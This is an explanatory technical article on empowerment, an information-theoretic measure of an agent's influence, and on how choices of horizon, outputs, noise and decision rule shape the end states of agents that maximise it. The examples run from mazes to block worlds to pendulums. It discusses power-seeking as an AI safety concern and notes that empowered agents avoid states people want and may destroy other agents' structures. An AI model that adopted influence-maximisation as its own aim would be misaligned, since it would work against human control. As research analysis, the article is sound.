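# Formal definitions of empowerment as an objective for AI agents, and the end states they imply

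## Empowerment as a score, as an objective, and what would count as its end state

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a general substitute for the goals that engineers design by hand for adaptive systems. Since then, some researchers have built agents that raise their own empowerment, and others have proposed assistants that raise a person's. Both lines of work matter for AI safety because optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of goals, and people may lose it through many transfers that each look unremarkable (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*). Tracking either process requires a numerical measure of power.

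If a machine were good at pursuing a numerical measure of influence, its effects on the world would depend on several choices that the definition leaves to the designer. Some of these choices look like technicalities until one works through a case.

### Why anyone wanted such a measure

A utility function assigns a number to each situation so that a system can prefer one to another. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv complain that designers have to write and tweak these functions case by case, whereas living things seem to manage with something more general. One candidate is homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and blood sugar, but only the mechanism is general, because evolution still has to select the variables for each kind of organism. A species also cannot learn everything through the deaths of its members, because populations are often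 small and a single error can kill. The researchers therefore conjecture that there is a utility function that any organism could use and that needs only local knowledge, without a long history of past experience.

Their examples are a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a person. The bacterium does better with more sugar, the chimpanzee does better with higher status in its group, and the person does better with more money in the bank. A utility function based on sugar would be no use for the chimpanzee, but each of these goods increases what its owner can do next. A well-fed bacterium lives longer and can reach more places to reproduce, status gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives the person more opportunities. The researchers' slogan is "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Players of the board game Othello found something similar when they began to value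 "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

The number of actions available to an agent does not measure its options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (also 2005) that an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control. By contrast, an agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has two futures to choose from. One action may also have different results on different occasions. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study communication, deals with both complications.

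In *Empowerment*, a review of the first years of this research, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) split the conjecture into three hypotheses: that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they maximised empowerment, that evolution tends to increase it, and that artificial agents which maximise it will do things useful for many goals. They grant that nobody has a conclusive argument for any of the three. They also note that the third is limited because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state where it has little empowerment, even if a person wants that state.

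### Influence in bits

The standard model is a world with a set of states. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the world moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a). A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The horizon is the number of future steps over which the agent's influence is counted.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable X is before anyone observes it:

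H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has 0. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty that remains about Y, on average, for someone who knows X. The difference between the two is the mutual information, the number of bits that X reveals about Y on average:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Channel capacity is the largest value that the mutual information can take when the sender is free to choose how often to use each input:

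C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Suppose a person sets a switch to "on" or "off", and a lamp matches the switch with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. Whichever setting the person picks, the remaining uncertainty about the lamp is h(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, where h is the entropy of an outcome with two possibilities. How often the person picks each setting doesn't change that term, but it does change H(Y), the entropy of the lamp's state, which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they pick both equally often. So the capacity is 1 − h(0.1), about 0.53 bits. If the lamp always matched the switch, the capacity would be 1 bit, and if the switch had no effect, it would be 0. It would also be 1 bit if the lamp always did the opposite, since the lamp's state would still depend entirely on the person's choice.

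The maximisation makes this a measure of what the person could do. Someone who picks "on" nine times in ten sends only about 0.21 bits through the 0.9 switch, and someone who always picks "on" sends none, but the capacity is 0.53 bits for both of them. The maximisation also turns a measure of correlation into a measure of control. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can be high when a timer drives both the person's routine and the lamp. Capacity assumes that the sender chooses the input freely, so Salge and colleagues require a channel in which common causes and influence from output to input have been ruled out.

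The empowerment of a state s is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to what follows:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A may be a single action or, as in the original papers, a sequence of n actions followed by an observation. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the formula as requiring both a variety of achievable outcomes, which makes H(S′) large, and control over which of them occurs, which keeps H(S′|A) small. In a deterministic environment, H(S′|A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart.

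An agent's empowerment therefore depends on which outcomes it can tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It differs only if the outcome includes the feeling in one's hands as well as the visible page. They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. The patient never perceives this power and so, on their definition, does not have it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, accordingly describe empowerment as the options "available and visible to the organism". *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of outcomes explicit by using a matrix to select the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control, and it does not count influence over anything else.

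### From a score to an objective

E(s) is a score for one state. An objective also needs a rule for combining scores at different times and acting on the result. Salge and colleagues make this point when they discuss control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that they compare scores at a single state, whereas a deployed objective would aggregate over all the states that the robot's policy visits, which can change the policy's rating.

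Under the simplest, greedy rule, the agent moves to the immediate successor state with the highest empowerment. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes a version that breaks ties at random. When actions have uncertain results, the agent can take the action with the highest average empowerment over the possible successors. A second rule maximises a discounted sum of empowerment over future states, E(s₁)γ + E(s₂)γ² + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later states less weight. A third adds empowerment, weighted by β, to the reward for an ordinary task.

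These rules can send an agent to different places even when they use the same score. For example, suppose an agent starts in the hall of a four-room building, where it can stay, enter the study or enter the passage. The study has no exit, but one action there can set three lamps to any pattern. From the passage, the agent can only stay there or enter the workshop, which also has no exit but has five lamps that one action can set to any pattern. If the agent observes the room and the lamps, and the horizon is one step, the scores are log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits for the hall, 3 for the study, 1 for the passage and 5 for the workshop.

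A greedy agent enters the study and never leaves. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises the discounted sum goes through the dull passage to reach the workshop, because that route is worth 41.4 and the study is worth 27. Below γ = 0.5, the study is worth more. Suppose the agent also earns a reward of 1 per step for guarding the passage. It stays at its post if β is 0.1 but goes through to the lamps if β is 1.

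The word "policy" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the distribution used to compute empowerment or to the one the agent acts on. The maximisation inside E(s) produces the distribution over actions that would send the most information, but an agent that seeks empowered states need not act on it. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) separates the two possibilities and presents a learning method for each. In the first, the agent is rewarded for the information that its own behaviour sends, so both meanings refer to the same policy. In the second, the system learns empowerment values beforehand and adds them to the task reward as a fixed bonus. In the four-room building, an agent rewarded purely for the information it sends would go to the workshop and reset the lamps at random for ever,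 while an agent that only seeks the room with the highest score could leave the lamps alone.

### What a designer must fix before there is an end state

The end state of an objective is the condition of the world that an agent pursuing the objective well would bring about and keep. It may be a cycle, as with the flickering lamps. The objective may also only partly determine the end state. For example, all 32 lamp patterns in the workshop score 5 bits, so an agent that seeks high scores has no reason to prefer one of them. The end state can also differ from the highest-scoring state, because the agent may be unable to reach or hold that state.

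As the building example shows, whether a definition of empowerment implies a particular end state depends heavily on whose actions count, which outputs count, the time horizon, the amount of noise, and the rule the agent uses to choose its actions.

| Outputs that count | Horizon | Lamps in the workshop | Rule | Where the agent ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room and lamps | 1 step | Always obey | Greedy | Study |
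| Room and lamps | 1 step | Always obey | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Workshop |
| Room and lamps | 1 step | Each obeys with probability 0.9 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Study |
| Room and lamps | 2 steps | Always obey | Greedy | Passage |
| Room only | 1 step | Always obey | Greedy | Hall |

In the third row, each workshop lamp has the unreliable switch described earlier, so the five lamps together give about 2.66 bits, less than the three reliable lamps in the study. In the fourth row, an agent in the passage can, within two steps, either produce any of the 32 lamp patterns in the workshop or still be in the passage. That makes 33 outcomes, or 5.04 bits. Once in the workshop it has only 32 outcomes, or 5 bits, so it stays in the passage and never enters. If only the room counts, the lamps add nothing to the score, and the agent stays in the hall, which has the most doors.

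The choice of whose actions to count matters at least as much. An agent that scored the influence of a human in the building instead of its own would have reason to lead that person to the lamps, but no reason to go there itself.

In a continuous world, whether empowerment gives a usable score can depend on noise. An agent with noiseless actions and sensors of unlimited precision has infinite capacity, since a single real number can carry any amount of information. Designers therefore add noise to the model, which requires an assumption about which differences are too small to matter. Salge and colleagues report that a simulated pendulum under greedy control can come to rest upright or hanging down, or keep swinging, depending on the length of the time step and a limit on the power of its actions. The measure they had promoted as task-independent doesn't have a task written into its formula,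 but whoever chooses the sensors, horizon and power limit considerably influences what the agent does.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a fully specified score. They take the human's actions as the input and the whole sequence of states as the output, fix a window of T steps, hold the robot's policy constant, and let the human react to what happens along the way (a closed loop; in an open loop, the human would commit to every action in advance). These choices let them prove inequalities, but they do not claim that the quantity is a safe objective.

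Claims about end states also rest on different kinds of evidence, and the work of Leibfried and colleagues includes both a proof and experiments. For models with finitely many states and bounded rewards, they prove that their combined objective has a unique set of optimal values and that a step-by-step procedure converges to them. The proof does not identify the states in which an agent would settle, which depend on the particular world. In a small grid world, their computed values for empowerment alone were high in open areas and low near corners and dead ends. In a simulator of robot bodies, with ten random seeds per run, the empowerment term improved early learning on three pendulum tasks and some walking tasks, but it did not always help a strong standard method. The researchers suggest that a task may reward states with low empowerment, so that the two parts of the objective conflict.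 This interpretation fits the results but is not proved.

The theorem and the simulated robot experiments do not cover a capable system acting in the real world. Extending the results to such a system requires assuming that its model includes the options that matter, that nothing decisive happens just beyond the time horizon, and that the system pursues the formula rather than some by-product of its training. An assistant also has to model people accurately, because the bounds of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply to the human as the robot models them, and to the actual person only as far as the model matches.

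## Mazes and block worlds: the original n-step definition

The original definition describes an agent that makes n moves and then looks once at the result. Klyubin and colleagues published it in 2005. Let Aⁿ be the whole sequence of moves and S′ the reading of the agent's sensor after the last of them. The n-step empowerment of a starting state s is the capacity of the channel from the sequence to the reading:

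Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S′ | s)

Here p(aⁿ) is a distribution over complete action sequences. An agent with three actions and a horizon of four steps has 81 sequences, which the formula treats as 81 separate inputs. Researchers still use this form, for instance in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a 2025 review.

The agent fixes its action sequence in advance, so the measure is open loop. Klyubin and colleagues note in their 2008 paper that later actions could depend on earlier readings, but that this would make the computation harder. In a deterministic world, the difference doesn't matter if the agent knows where it starts, because it can predict every reading.

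Knowing its starting point can greatly affect an agent's empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) give an extreme case in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. On an infinite grid, an agent that knows its coordinates and can step in four directions has 2 bits of empowerment. If it doesn't know where it is, its position after a step carries no information about which step it took, and its empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues use the term contextual empowerment when the agent has such knowledge, and it is never lower than empowerment without that knowledge. Their physical example is a Sony robot dog with a distance sensor in its head. Tilting the head affects the reading differently when a book stands in front of the dog, so knowing whether the book is there raises the dog's empowerment.

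### Computing the capacity

The definition requires a search over all possible distributions of sequences. The usual method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It improves a guess in rounds:

1. Start with a distribution p(aⁿ) that gives every sequence some probability. The usual choice is to make them all equally likely.
2. Work out how often each reading would then occur: q(s′) = Σ p(aⁿ) p(s′|aⁿ), summing over the sequences.
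3. For each sequence, compute D(aⁿ) = Σ p(s′|aⁿ) log₂ [p(s′|aⁿ) / q(s′)], summing over the readings. This is the number of bits by which the results of that sequence stand out from the average.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power D(aⁿ), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the answer is accurate enough. The capacity always lies between log₂ Σ p(aⁿ) 2^D(aⁿ) and the largest D(aⁿ), so the gap between these two numbers limits the error.

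The algorithm shifts probability from sequences that duplicate others' results to sequences with distinctive results. Suppose an agent stands at the left end of a corridor and can go left, go right or stay, with a horizon of one step. Going left bumps into the wall, so it has the same result as staying. The first guess gives each action a probability of 1/3, which makes the end cell twice as likely as its neighbour. D is then 0.58 for "left" and "stay", and 1.58 for "right". Step 4 changes the probabilities to 1/4 for "left", 1/4 for "stay" and 1/2 for "right". The two cells are now equally likely, every D equals 1, and the algorithm stops at a capacity of 1 bit.

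Convergence is slower with noise. If "right" fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was, the probability of choosing "right" goes from 0.33 to 0.36 to 0.37 and approaches 0.40. The capacity is only about 0.32 bits, less than a third of its value when the action always worked.

The first example took a single round because its world is deterministic. In such a world, each sequence leads to one reading, so D(aⁿ) is −log₂ q(s′). Step 4 divides the probability of each sequence by the probability of its endpoint, which makes all endpoints equally likely in one round. With M distinguishable endpoints, the n-step empowerment is log₂ M, the value already given for deterministic worlds, so it can be computed by counting endpoints. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, ran the full algorithm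 on a deterministic grid anyway and report that three or four rounds were typically enough with a very strict stopping rule.

The number of sequences is a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. With nine actions, there are 59,049 five-step sequences, and each additional step multiplies that number by nine.

### A corridor of five cells

The corridor has five cells, and the sensor reports the agent's position. Because the agent can stay put, it can finish in any cell within n steps of its start. The table gives the score in bits, with the number of possible endpoints in brackets.

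| Horizon | End cells | Cells next to the ends | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 (2) | 1.58 (3) | 1.58 (3) |
| 2 steps | 1.58 (3) | 2.00 (4) | 2.32 (5) |
| 3 steps | 2.00 (4) | 2.32 (5) | 2.32 (5) |
| 4 steps | 2.32 (5) | 2.32 (5) | 2.32 (5) |

A greedy agent with a horizon of two steps walks to the middle and stays there. With a horizon of one or three steps, it leaves the end cells, but the remaining cells all score the same. With four steps, all cells score the same. The agent's behaviour then depends on the tie-breaking rule its programmer chose, and it may stand still forever or wander at random.

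This saturation occurs in any world with finitely many states, deterministic actions, a sensor that reports the full state, and an action that changes nothing. As the horizon grows, the set of possible endpoints never loses a member, because an agent that arrives early can wait. In a world of N states, the set stops growing after at most N − 1 steps. It then equals R(s), the set of all states the agent can ever reach from s, and the score is log₂ of the size of R(s).

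Suppose the agent moves from s to a new state s′. It could already reach anything reachable from s′ by going through s′, so the move cannot raise the score. If the agent can get back to s, then R(s) and R(s′) are the same set and the score does not change. If it cannot get back, R(s′) lacks at least s, so the score falls. With a long enough horizon, an agent that maximises its empowerment therefore avoids one-way moves, including moves into traps, and has no other preference.

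This agent is more conservative than the slogan about keeping one's options open might suggest. It will not go through a one-way door into a palace, however many rooms the palace has, because it already counts those rooms among its options while it stands outside. Similarly, suppose the agent in the corridor has a tank of fuel that it cannot refill, and each step burns one unit while staying burns none. If the sensor reports the fuel as well as the position, every step is a one-way move, so the agent stays where it is, even though it values the fuel for the places it could go.

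If the sensor reports only part of the state, a one-way move doesn't reduce empowerment as long as the agent can still produce all the same readings. If the world changes by itself, waiting no longer preserves the agent's options, and differences can appear at a long horizon that don't appear at a short one. If actions have uncertain results, counting endpoints is no longer enough to calculate empowerment.

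Saturation also depends on reading the sensor only once. In their other 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues allow the output to be the whole series of readings, although they use only the last one for simplicity. If the whole series is used in the corridor, an agent with four steps can produce 35 different histories of positions from an end cell and 69 from the middle, or 5.13 and 6.11 bits. The middle's lead approaches 1 bit as the horizon grows, so the agent has a reason to stand in the middle however long the horizon is.

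### Maps of a grid and a maze

In their 2005 grid-world experiments, Klyubin and colleagues mostly calculate empowerment for each position and draw it as a map, without letting an agent act on it. They begin with an infinite grid on which the agent can step in four directions or do nothing. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number, wherever it stands. This is 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. When n is large, doubling it adds only about 2 bits.

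They then put a box on the grid and recalculated the five-step scores. If the agent cannot move the box, the box blocks some paths, and the score near it falls to as low as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells instead of 61. If the agent can push the box and the sensor reports the box's position, the score near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. The researchers call the box an "extra reservoir for empowerment". In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues add that the score jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include such an object. A greedy agent would therefore have a reason to approach movable objects and avoid fixed ones, even though the formula has no term for boxes.

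Without a box sensor, the pushable box no longer attracts the agent. The box never gets in the agent's way, so every cell scores 5.93 bits again. A fixed box still lowers the score nearby, because it limits where the agent can go. The physical world is the same with and without the sensor, so the pushable box's value depends entirely on whether the agent can sense it.

The maze is a ten-by-ten grid with walls between some of the cells. With a horizon of one step, empowerment ranges from 1 bit in dead ends to 2.32 bits in cells with no walls around them. It ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits with five steps, and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits with ten. Klyubin and colleagues compared the ten-step map with the average distance from each cell to all the others. Cells with a short average distance tended to have high empowerment, though the match was rough.

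This was encouraging for a measure meant to be useful before an agent has a task, but the match depends on the horizon. The one-step map reflects only the nearest walls. In ten steps, the agent can already reach 85 of the 100 cells from the best cell. Once the horizon is as long as the longest route through the maze, every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so the map no longer shows which cells are central. The score picks out the centre of the maze at horizons in between, but the definition doesn't specify that range.

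An agent can also raise its empowerment by changing its body rather than its position. In their other 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre and evolved its sensor, using four-step empowerment as the fitness score. The evolutionary algorithm placed up to 20 sampling points around the agent, and the sensor reported which point received the strongest signal. Twenty possible readings can carry at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. The best sensors reached this limit when the agent started at the source or ten cells to one side of it, but only 2.81 bits when it started 20 cells away along both axes.

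The sensor's shape also changed with the agent's starting distance from the source. Near the source, the algorithm produced clusters of sampling points that registered roughly where the agent was, while further away it produced arcs that registered only the source's direction. Klyubin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008, moving the start out one cell at a time, and found that the best design switched abruptly from clusters to arcs at about 12 cells. They compare this to a phase transition in physics. In the 2005 experiment, they also fixed the sensor and let the actions evolve instead, and found that many different sets of actions achieved the same score.

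### Four rooms with food

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran an empowered agent in a grid world of four connected rooms, each with a food source in one corner. The agent can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and it loses one unit of energy per time step. If its energy runs out, it can never move again. It started with 30 units of energy at the centre of a room and followed the greedy rule, with random tie-breaking and a horizon of five steps.

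The agent settled in the middle of the room, where walls cut off the fewest endpoints. When its energy ran low, it went to the food, because an agent that is about to starve has few places left to go, and then it returned to the middle. The need for food kept it moving between these two spots for the rest of the run, and it visited only a small part of the building.

The researchers wanted a contrast to their own proposal, the maximum occupancy principle. It rewards an agent for the variety of its future behaviour, measured as a discounted sum of the entropy of its actions and, if the designer wishes, of the states that follow:

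V(s) = expected sum over t of γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. In the same four rooms, with β at zero, the maximum occupancy agent also went to the food when it had to. Once its energy was restored, it roamed through all four rooms over a run of 50,000 steps. This agent earns its reward only by doing varied things, whereas an empowered agent scores each state by what it could do there. An empowered agent can therefore score highly by standing in the doorway of a dozen rooms without entering any of them.

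The comparison supports this account of the greedy rule at a horizon of five steps, which is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that empowerment produces little variety in behaviour. They chose five steps to let the agent take other rooms into account while keeping the calculation manageable. The agent settles in the middle of the room because this horizon is shorter than the building. If the horizon took in the whole building, the middle of the room would lose its advantage, as the middle of the corridor did. Apart from trips to the food, the agent would face ties everywhere and wander, because it breaks ties at random.

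### An agent that can move blocks

In these experiments the agent changes little except its own position and energy. Salge and colleagues asked whether empowerment would also lead an agent to rebuild its surroundings, as beavers and people do. Their world, which resembles *Minecraft*, is a three-dimensional grid in which each cell is empty or contains earth, lava or the agent. The agent has twelve actions. It can step in four directions, climbing one block if necessary. It can pick up a block from any of the six adjacent cells or put one down there, but it can carry only one at a time. It can also destroy the block it is carrying or do nothing. The agent falls if there is nothing beneath it, but earth does not.

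The horizon was 15 steps, which gives about 15 quadrillion possible action sequences. The agent therefore tried 1,000 random sequences in a perfect simulation of the world, counted the different positions where they ended, and took the logarithm. It did this from the state each available action would lead to and chose the action with the highest estimated empowerment.

The estimate is either exact or too low, because sampling can miss endpoints but cannot add false ones. It is also biased towards endpoints that many sequences lead to. If one random sequence in a thousand reaches a certain position, the agent finds that position about 63 per cent of the time. If only one in ten thousand does, the chance falls below 10 per cent. Salge and colleagues came to see this as an advantage. An agent that samples reacts more to the loss of nearby options than to the loss of remote ones, and the randomness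 can help it leave places where any one step looks worse than staying.

Sampling also softens an objection to the definition. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Measured by exact channel capacity, that money is already within reach, although nobody could work out what to type. A safe with a six-digit code is a smaller example. Under the exact measure, its contents are available to anyone who can turn the dial. An agent that tries 1,000 random codes in its simulation has about one chance in a thousand of finding the one that opens the safe.

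#### Three bodies

The first experiment compared three agents that used the same rule but had different bodies. Each started on the surface of a world three blocks long, three wide and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. After 1,000 turns, the worlds looked quite different.

The standard agent, which can climb one block at a time, usually dug down and used the earth to build something like a staircase to the upper levels. The hole also served as a staircase. In the run the researchers plot, the agent's estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, and the agent then stayed mostly at the top of the stairs.

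For an agent that could fly, earth was only an obstacle. The agent dug out the central column and destroyed the blocks, but often left the corners standing because clearing them would have increased its empowerment too little for it to leave the middle.

The third agent could not climb, so if it dug itself into a hole, it could never get out. It usually stayed where it was and left the world unchanged. The positions it could reach by digging still counted towards its score, even though it would never dig those holes. This experiment shows the same problem as the fuel tank example. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only endpoints from which the agent could return. Under that rule, the unused holes would add nothing to the score.

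The researchers also calculated how well each world would suit the other bodies. The climber's world suited climbing better than flying, and the reverse was true of the flyer's world. The climber gained options from stairs and the flyer from empty space, so if they had shared a world, the flyer would have had reason to demolish the climber's staircase.

#### Lava and the limits of foresight

In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and the agent started on the smaller side. Touching the lava killed the agent, after which its actions had no effect. A dead agent has only one possible endpoint, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. The agent therefore avoided the lava, even though it was given no penalty for dying. The maze paper had suggested that empowerment would take account of a predator in the same way.

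In nearly every run, the agent first built a bridge. It picked up a block that was one step back from the bank, placed it over the stream and crossed. It compared only the states one step ahead and did not plan the bridge in advance, but each state's score covered 15 further steps, so picking up the right block already raised the number of places within reach. After the bridge, the runs diverged, probably because no later structure offered such a large gain.

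In the third experiment, the agent and a source of lava started in opposite corners of a world eight blocks long. The lava stood above ground level and spread by one block every five turns. In about 50 trials, no agent died. Most often, the agent ended up on a small island, sometimes a single block where it stood and did nothing. The next most common outcome was a cave, which the agent sealed from above and then enlarged. In other runs, it stopped the lava with a dam and a trench and kept some of the surface. All runs started from the same position, so the differences came from the random sampling.

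The agent spent the opening turns moving to the middle, digging and placing blocks more or less at random, because all its actions led to nearly the same number of positions, between 55 and 65. It simulated only 15 steps ahead, in which the lava spreads three times, so its simulations included the beginning of the flood but never the end. If they had included the end, it would presumably have started on a dam at once. Instead, it began to respond when the lava came close enough to cut short many of its sampled sequences, and what it did then depended largely on where its earlier blocks happened to be. It could build a dam mostly when some of them were already in the right places by accident.

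Salge and colleagues did not vary the horizon, so they can't say how much a longer one would have helped. They expect it would help with distant events, but warn that 1,000 samples would then give a worse estimate, because there would be more endpoints to find. The saturation argument doesn't apply here, since waiting does not hold back lava, and a longer horizon would give the agent a reason to act early. The survival record is good evidence that empowerment can keep an agent alive in a small world that it can simulate perfectly. It is weaker evidence about what state the agent will leave that world in, because a one-block island is a poor result when the agent could have had a cave.

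### Choosing the output

The climber built stairs partly because Salge and colleagues counted only the positions it could reach. Their simulation treated two outcomes as the same if the agent finished in the same cell, whatever it had done to the blocks. They acknowledge that this choice directs the agent towards mobility, and they expect that an agent that also sensed the blocks around it would have reason to build other things. In earlier simulations they cite, agents that could sense how many others were nearby formed clusters, because an agent on its own can do little to change its number of neighbours.

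If the output had included the position of every block, destroying earth would have permanently reduced the agent's options. The flying agent might then have kept the blocks it destroyed, since each movable block would have increased the number of arrangements it could produce. The pushable box example from 2005 already shows that an object is valuable to an empowered agent if the agent can move it and the output registers the change.

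Klyubin and colleagues took the sensor as the output on principle, because they wanted a quantity an agent could calculate from its own point of view. They noticed an odd consequence, which they illustrate with an imagined animal that lives in total darkness. Evolution for empowerment would remove the animal's eyes if maintaining them used resources. But if the animal could produce a flash of light that its own eyes could see, evolution would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing was useful.

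Cannell bases an objection on this. He writes that in a world made of text, an agent could nearly maximise the capacity from its actions to its observations with an echo command, which prints whatever the agent types. Two letters from an alphabet of 26 can form 676 combinations, so an agent that types two letters and sees them on the screen has 9.4 bits of empowerment, compared with 7.79 bits over five steps for the best position near the pushable box. A mirror works in much the same way in a three-dimensional world, because an agent with a camera can see every posture it adopts. An agent that maximised empowerment could therefore stay in front of the mirror indefinitely.

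Cannell's remedy is to use the world state that the agent's own model predicts as the output, so that sensor readings are only part of what counts. This would change very little in the early grid worlds, where the sensor often reported everything that could vary and the "state" was a short list of coordinates that the programmers had written.

Outside a grid world, the designer has to list what the description of the world includes. Letters on a screen are part of the world, and a model that records each of them still gives the echo command 9.4 bits. Leaving out text on screens removes those bits, but it also leaves out every message that the agent might send to someone who reads it. The designer must also choose how much detail to record. Suppose an agent on a beach can place each of ten pebbles on either side of a line. If the description includes the pebbles, this gives the agent 10 bits.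 Control over the gate of a dam, which can be open or shut, gives it 1 bit, plus any bits from effects on the valley below that the description records within the horizon. If the horizon ends before the water arrives, or the description includes only the gate, the agent will choose control over the pebbles instead of the dam.

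## Balancing a pendulum: noise, units and feedback

Counting outcomes works in a grid world but not for a motor-driven pendulum, where every slightly different push leaves the pendulum at a slightly different angle. Jung, Polani and Stone therefore added noise to their model in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012). Their simulated agent had no task, but it swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced.

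### A weak motor and no goal

The pendulum has a mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 1 metre. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 9.81 newton-metres on it and the motor supplies at most 5, so the agent has to rock the pendulum back and forth to build up enough energy to raise it. The agent picks one of five torques every 0.2 seconds, so over a horizon of three steps there are 125 possible torque sequences.

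To score a state, Jung and colleagues predict the angle and angular velocity that each sequence would produce. They put a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of possible outcomes around each prediction, with a variance of 0.01 in both quantities. They then run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Because the angle and angular velocity are continuous, the sum over readings in the algorithm's third step becomes an integral, which they estimate from 200 random points drawn from each cloud. They compare every point with all 125 clouds, so the work grows with the square of the number of sequences.

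The agent, following the greedy rule, started with the pendulum hanging at rest, swung it up without wasted movement, and held it upright for the rest of a 20-second run. Jung and colleagues also computed the best policy for an agent whose explicit goal was to get the pendulum upright as fast as possible, and the two agents behaved almost identically.

The same method kept a simulated bicycle from falling. A bicycle that leans more than 12 degrees stays down whatever the rider does, so its empowerment is zero, and the agent steered away from that state from a wide range of starting positions. The third system was the acrobot, a two-link robot that resembles a gymnast on a high bar and has a motor only at the hips. It swung up into a handstand and stayed there. Full torque in either direction cannot hold a handstand, so the researchers added a balancing action computed for that position. The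 agent still had to reach the handstand and choose that action, but this is weaker evidence than the pendulum that the goal came from the physics alone.

In a further experiment, the agent had to learn the pendulum's physics while acting. It reached steady performance after three episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that, unlike the empowered agent, was given the goal of balancing, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely its grid divided the states. Differences unrelated to empowerment explain part of this gap. The empowered agent used a model that assumes smooth physics and generalises between nearby states, whereas RMAX had to visit its grid cells one by one and find the reward. Once RMAX had learned, it did somewhat better at the balancing goal.

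### Why the upright position scores highest

Near the upright position, gravity amplifies small pushes. If a brief push gives a pendulum balanced upright at rest an angular velocity of 0.1 radians per second, it moves about 5.9 degrees in 0.6 seconds. The same push moves a pendulum hanging at rest only about 1.7 degrees in that time, because gravity pulls it back. The instability at the top makes the position hard to hold, but it also lets the agent reach more distinguishable futures from there, which is why the agent values the position. Within about 30 degrees of upright, the motor is also stronger than gravity, so the agent can stop a slow fall or let it continue.

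Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) generalized this in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. They assume that the agent's actions are weak enough that each one shifts the outcome in proportion to its size. Empowerment then depends on how sensitive the later state is to the actions, and one can calculate it with a formula from communications engineering.

In the simplest case, a push A shifts one outcome Y by gA, where g is the gain, and noise Z with variance N is added:

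Y = gA + Z

The capacity would be infinite if pushes could be arbitrarily strong, so the designer sets a power budget P, the largest permitted average of A². The signal power, S = g²P, is the variance that the agent can give the outcome. The variance of Y is then at most S + N. For a given variance, the Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy, ½ log₂(2πe × variance), and Y has that distribution if the pushes do. Once the push is known, only the noise is uncertain, with entropy ½ log₂(2πeN). Subtracting the second entropy from the first gives the capacity:

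C = ½ log₂(S + N) − ½ log₂ N = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

In the brief-push example, the gain is about 3.4 times higher at the top than at the bottom. If the signal is much stronger than the noise, this raises empowerment by log₂ 3.4, or about 1.7 bits.

With several pushes and several outcomes, the gain becomes a matrix. Tiomkin and colleagues calculate it along the path that the system would follow if the agent did nothing. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into independent channels, in each of which one combination of pushes moves one combination of outcomes. If channel i has gain gᵢ and receives power pᵢ, the capacity is

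C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ²pᵢ/N), where the pᵢ add up to P

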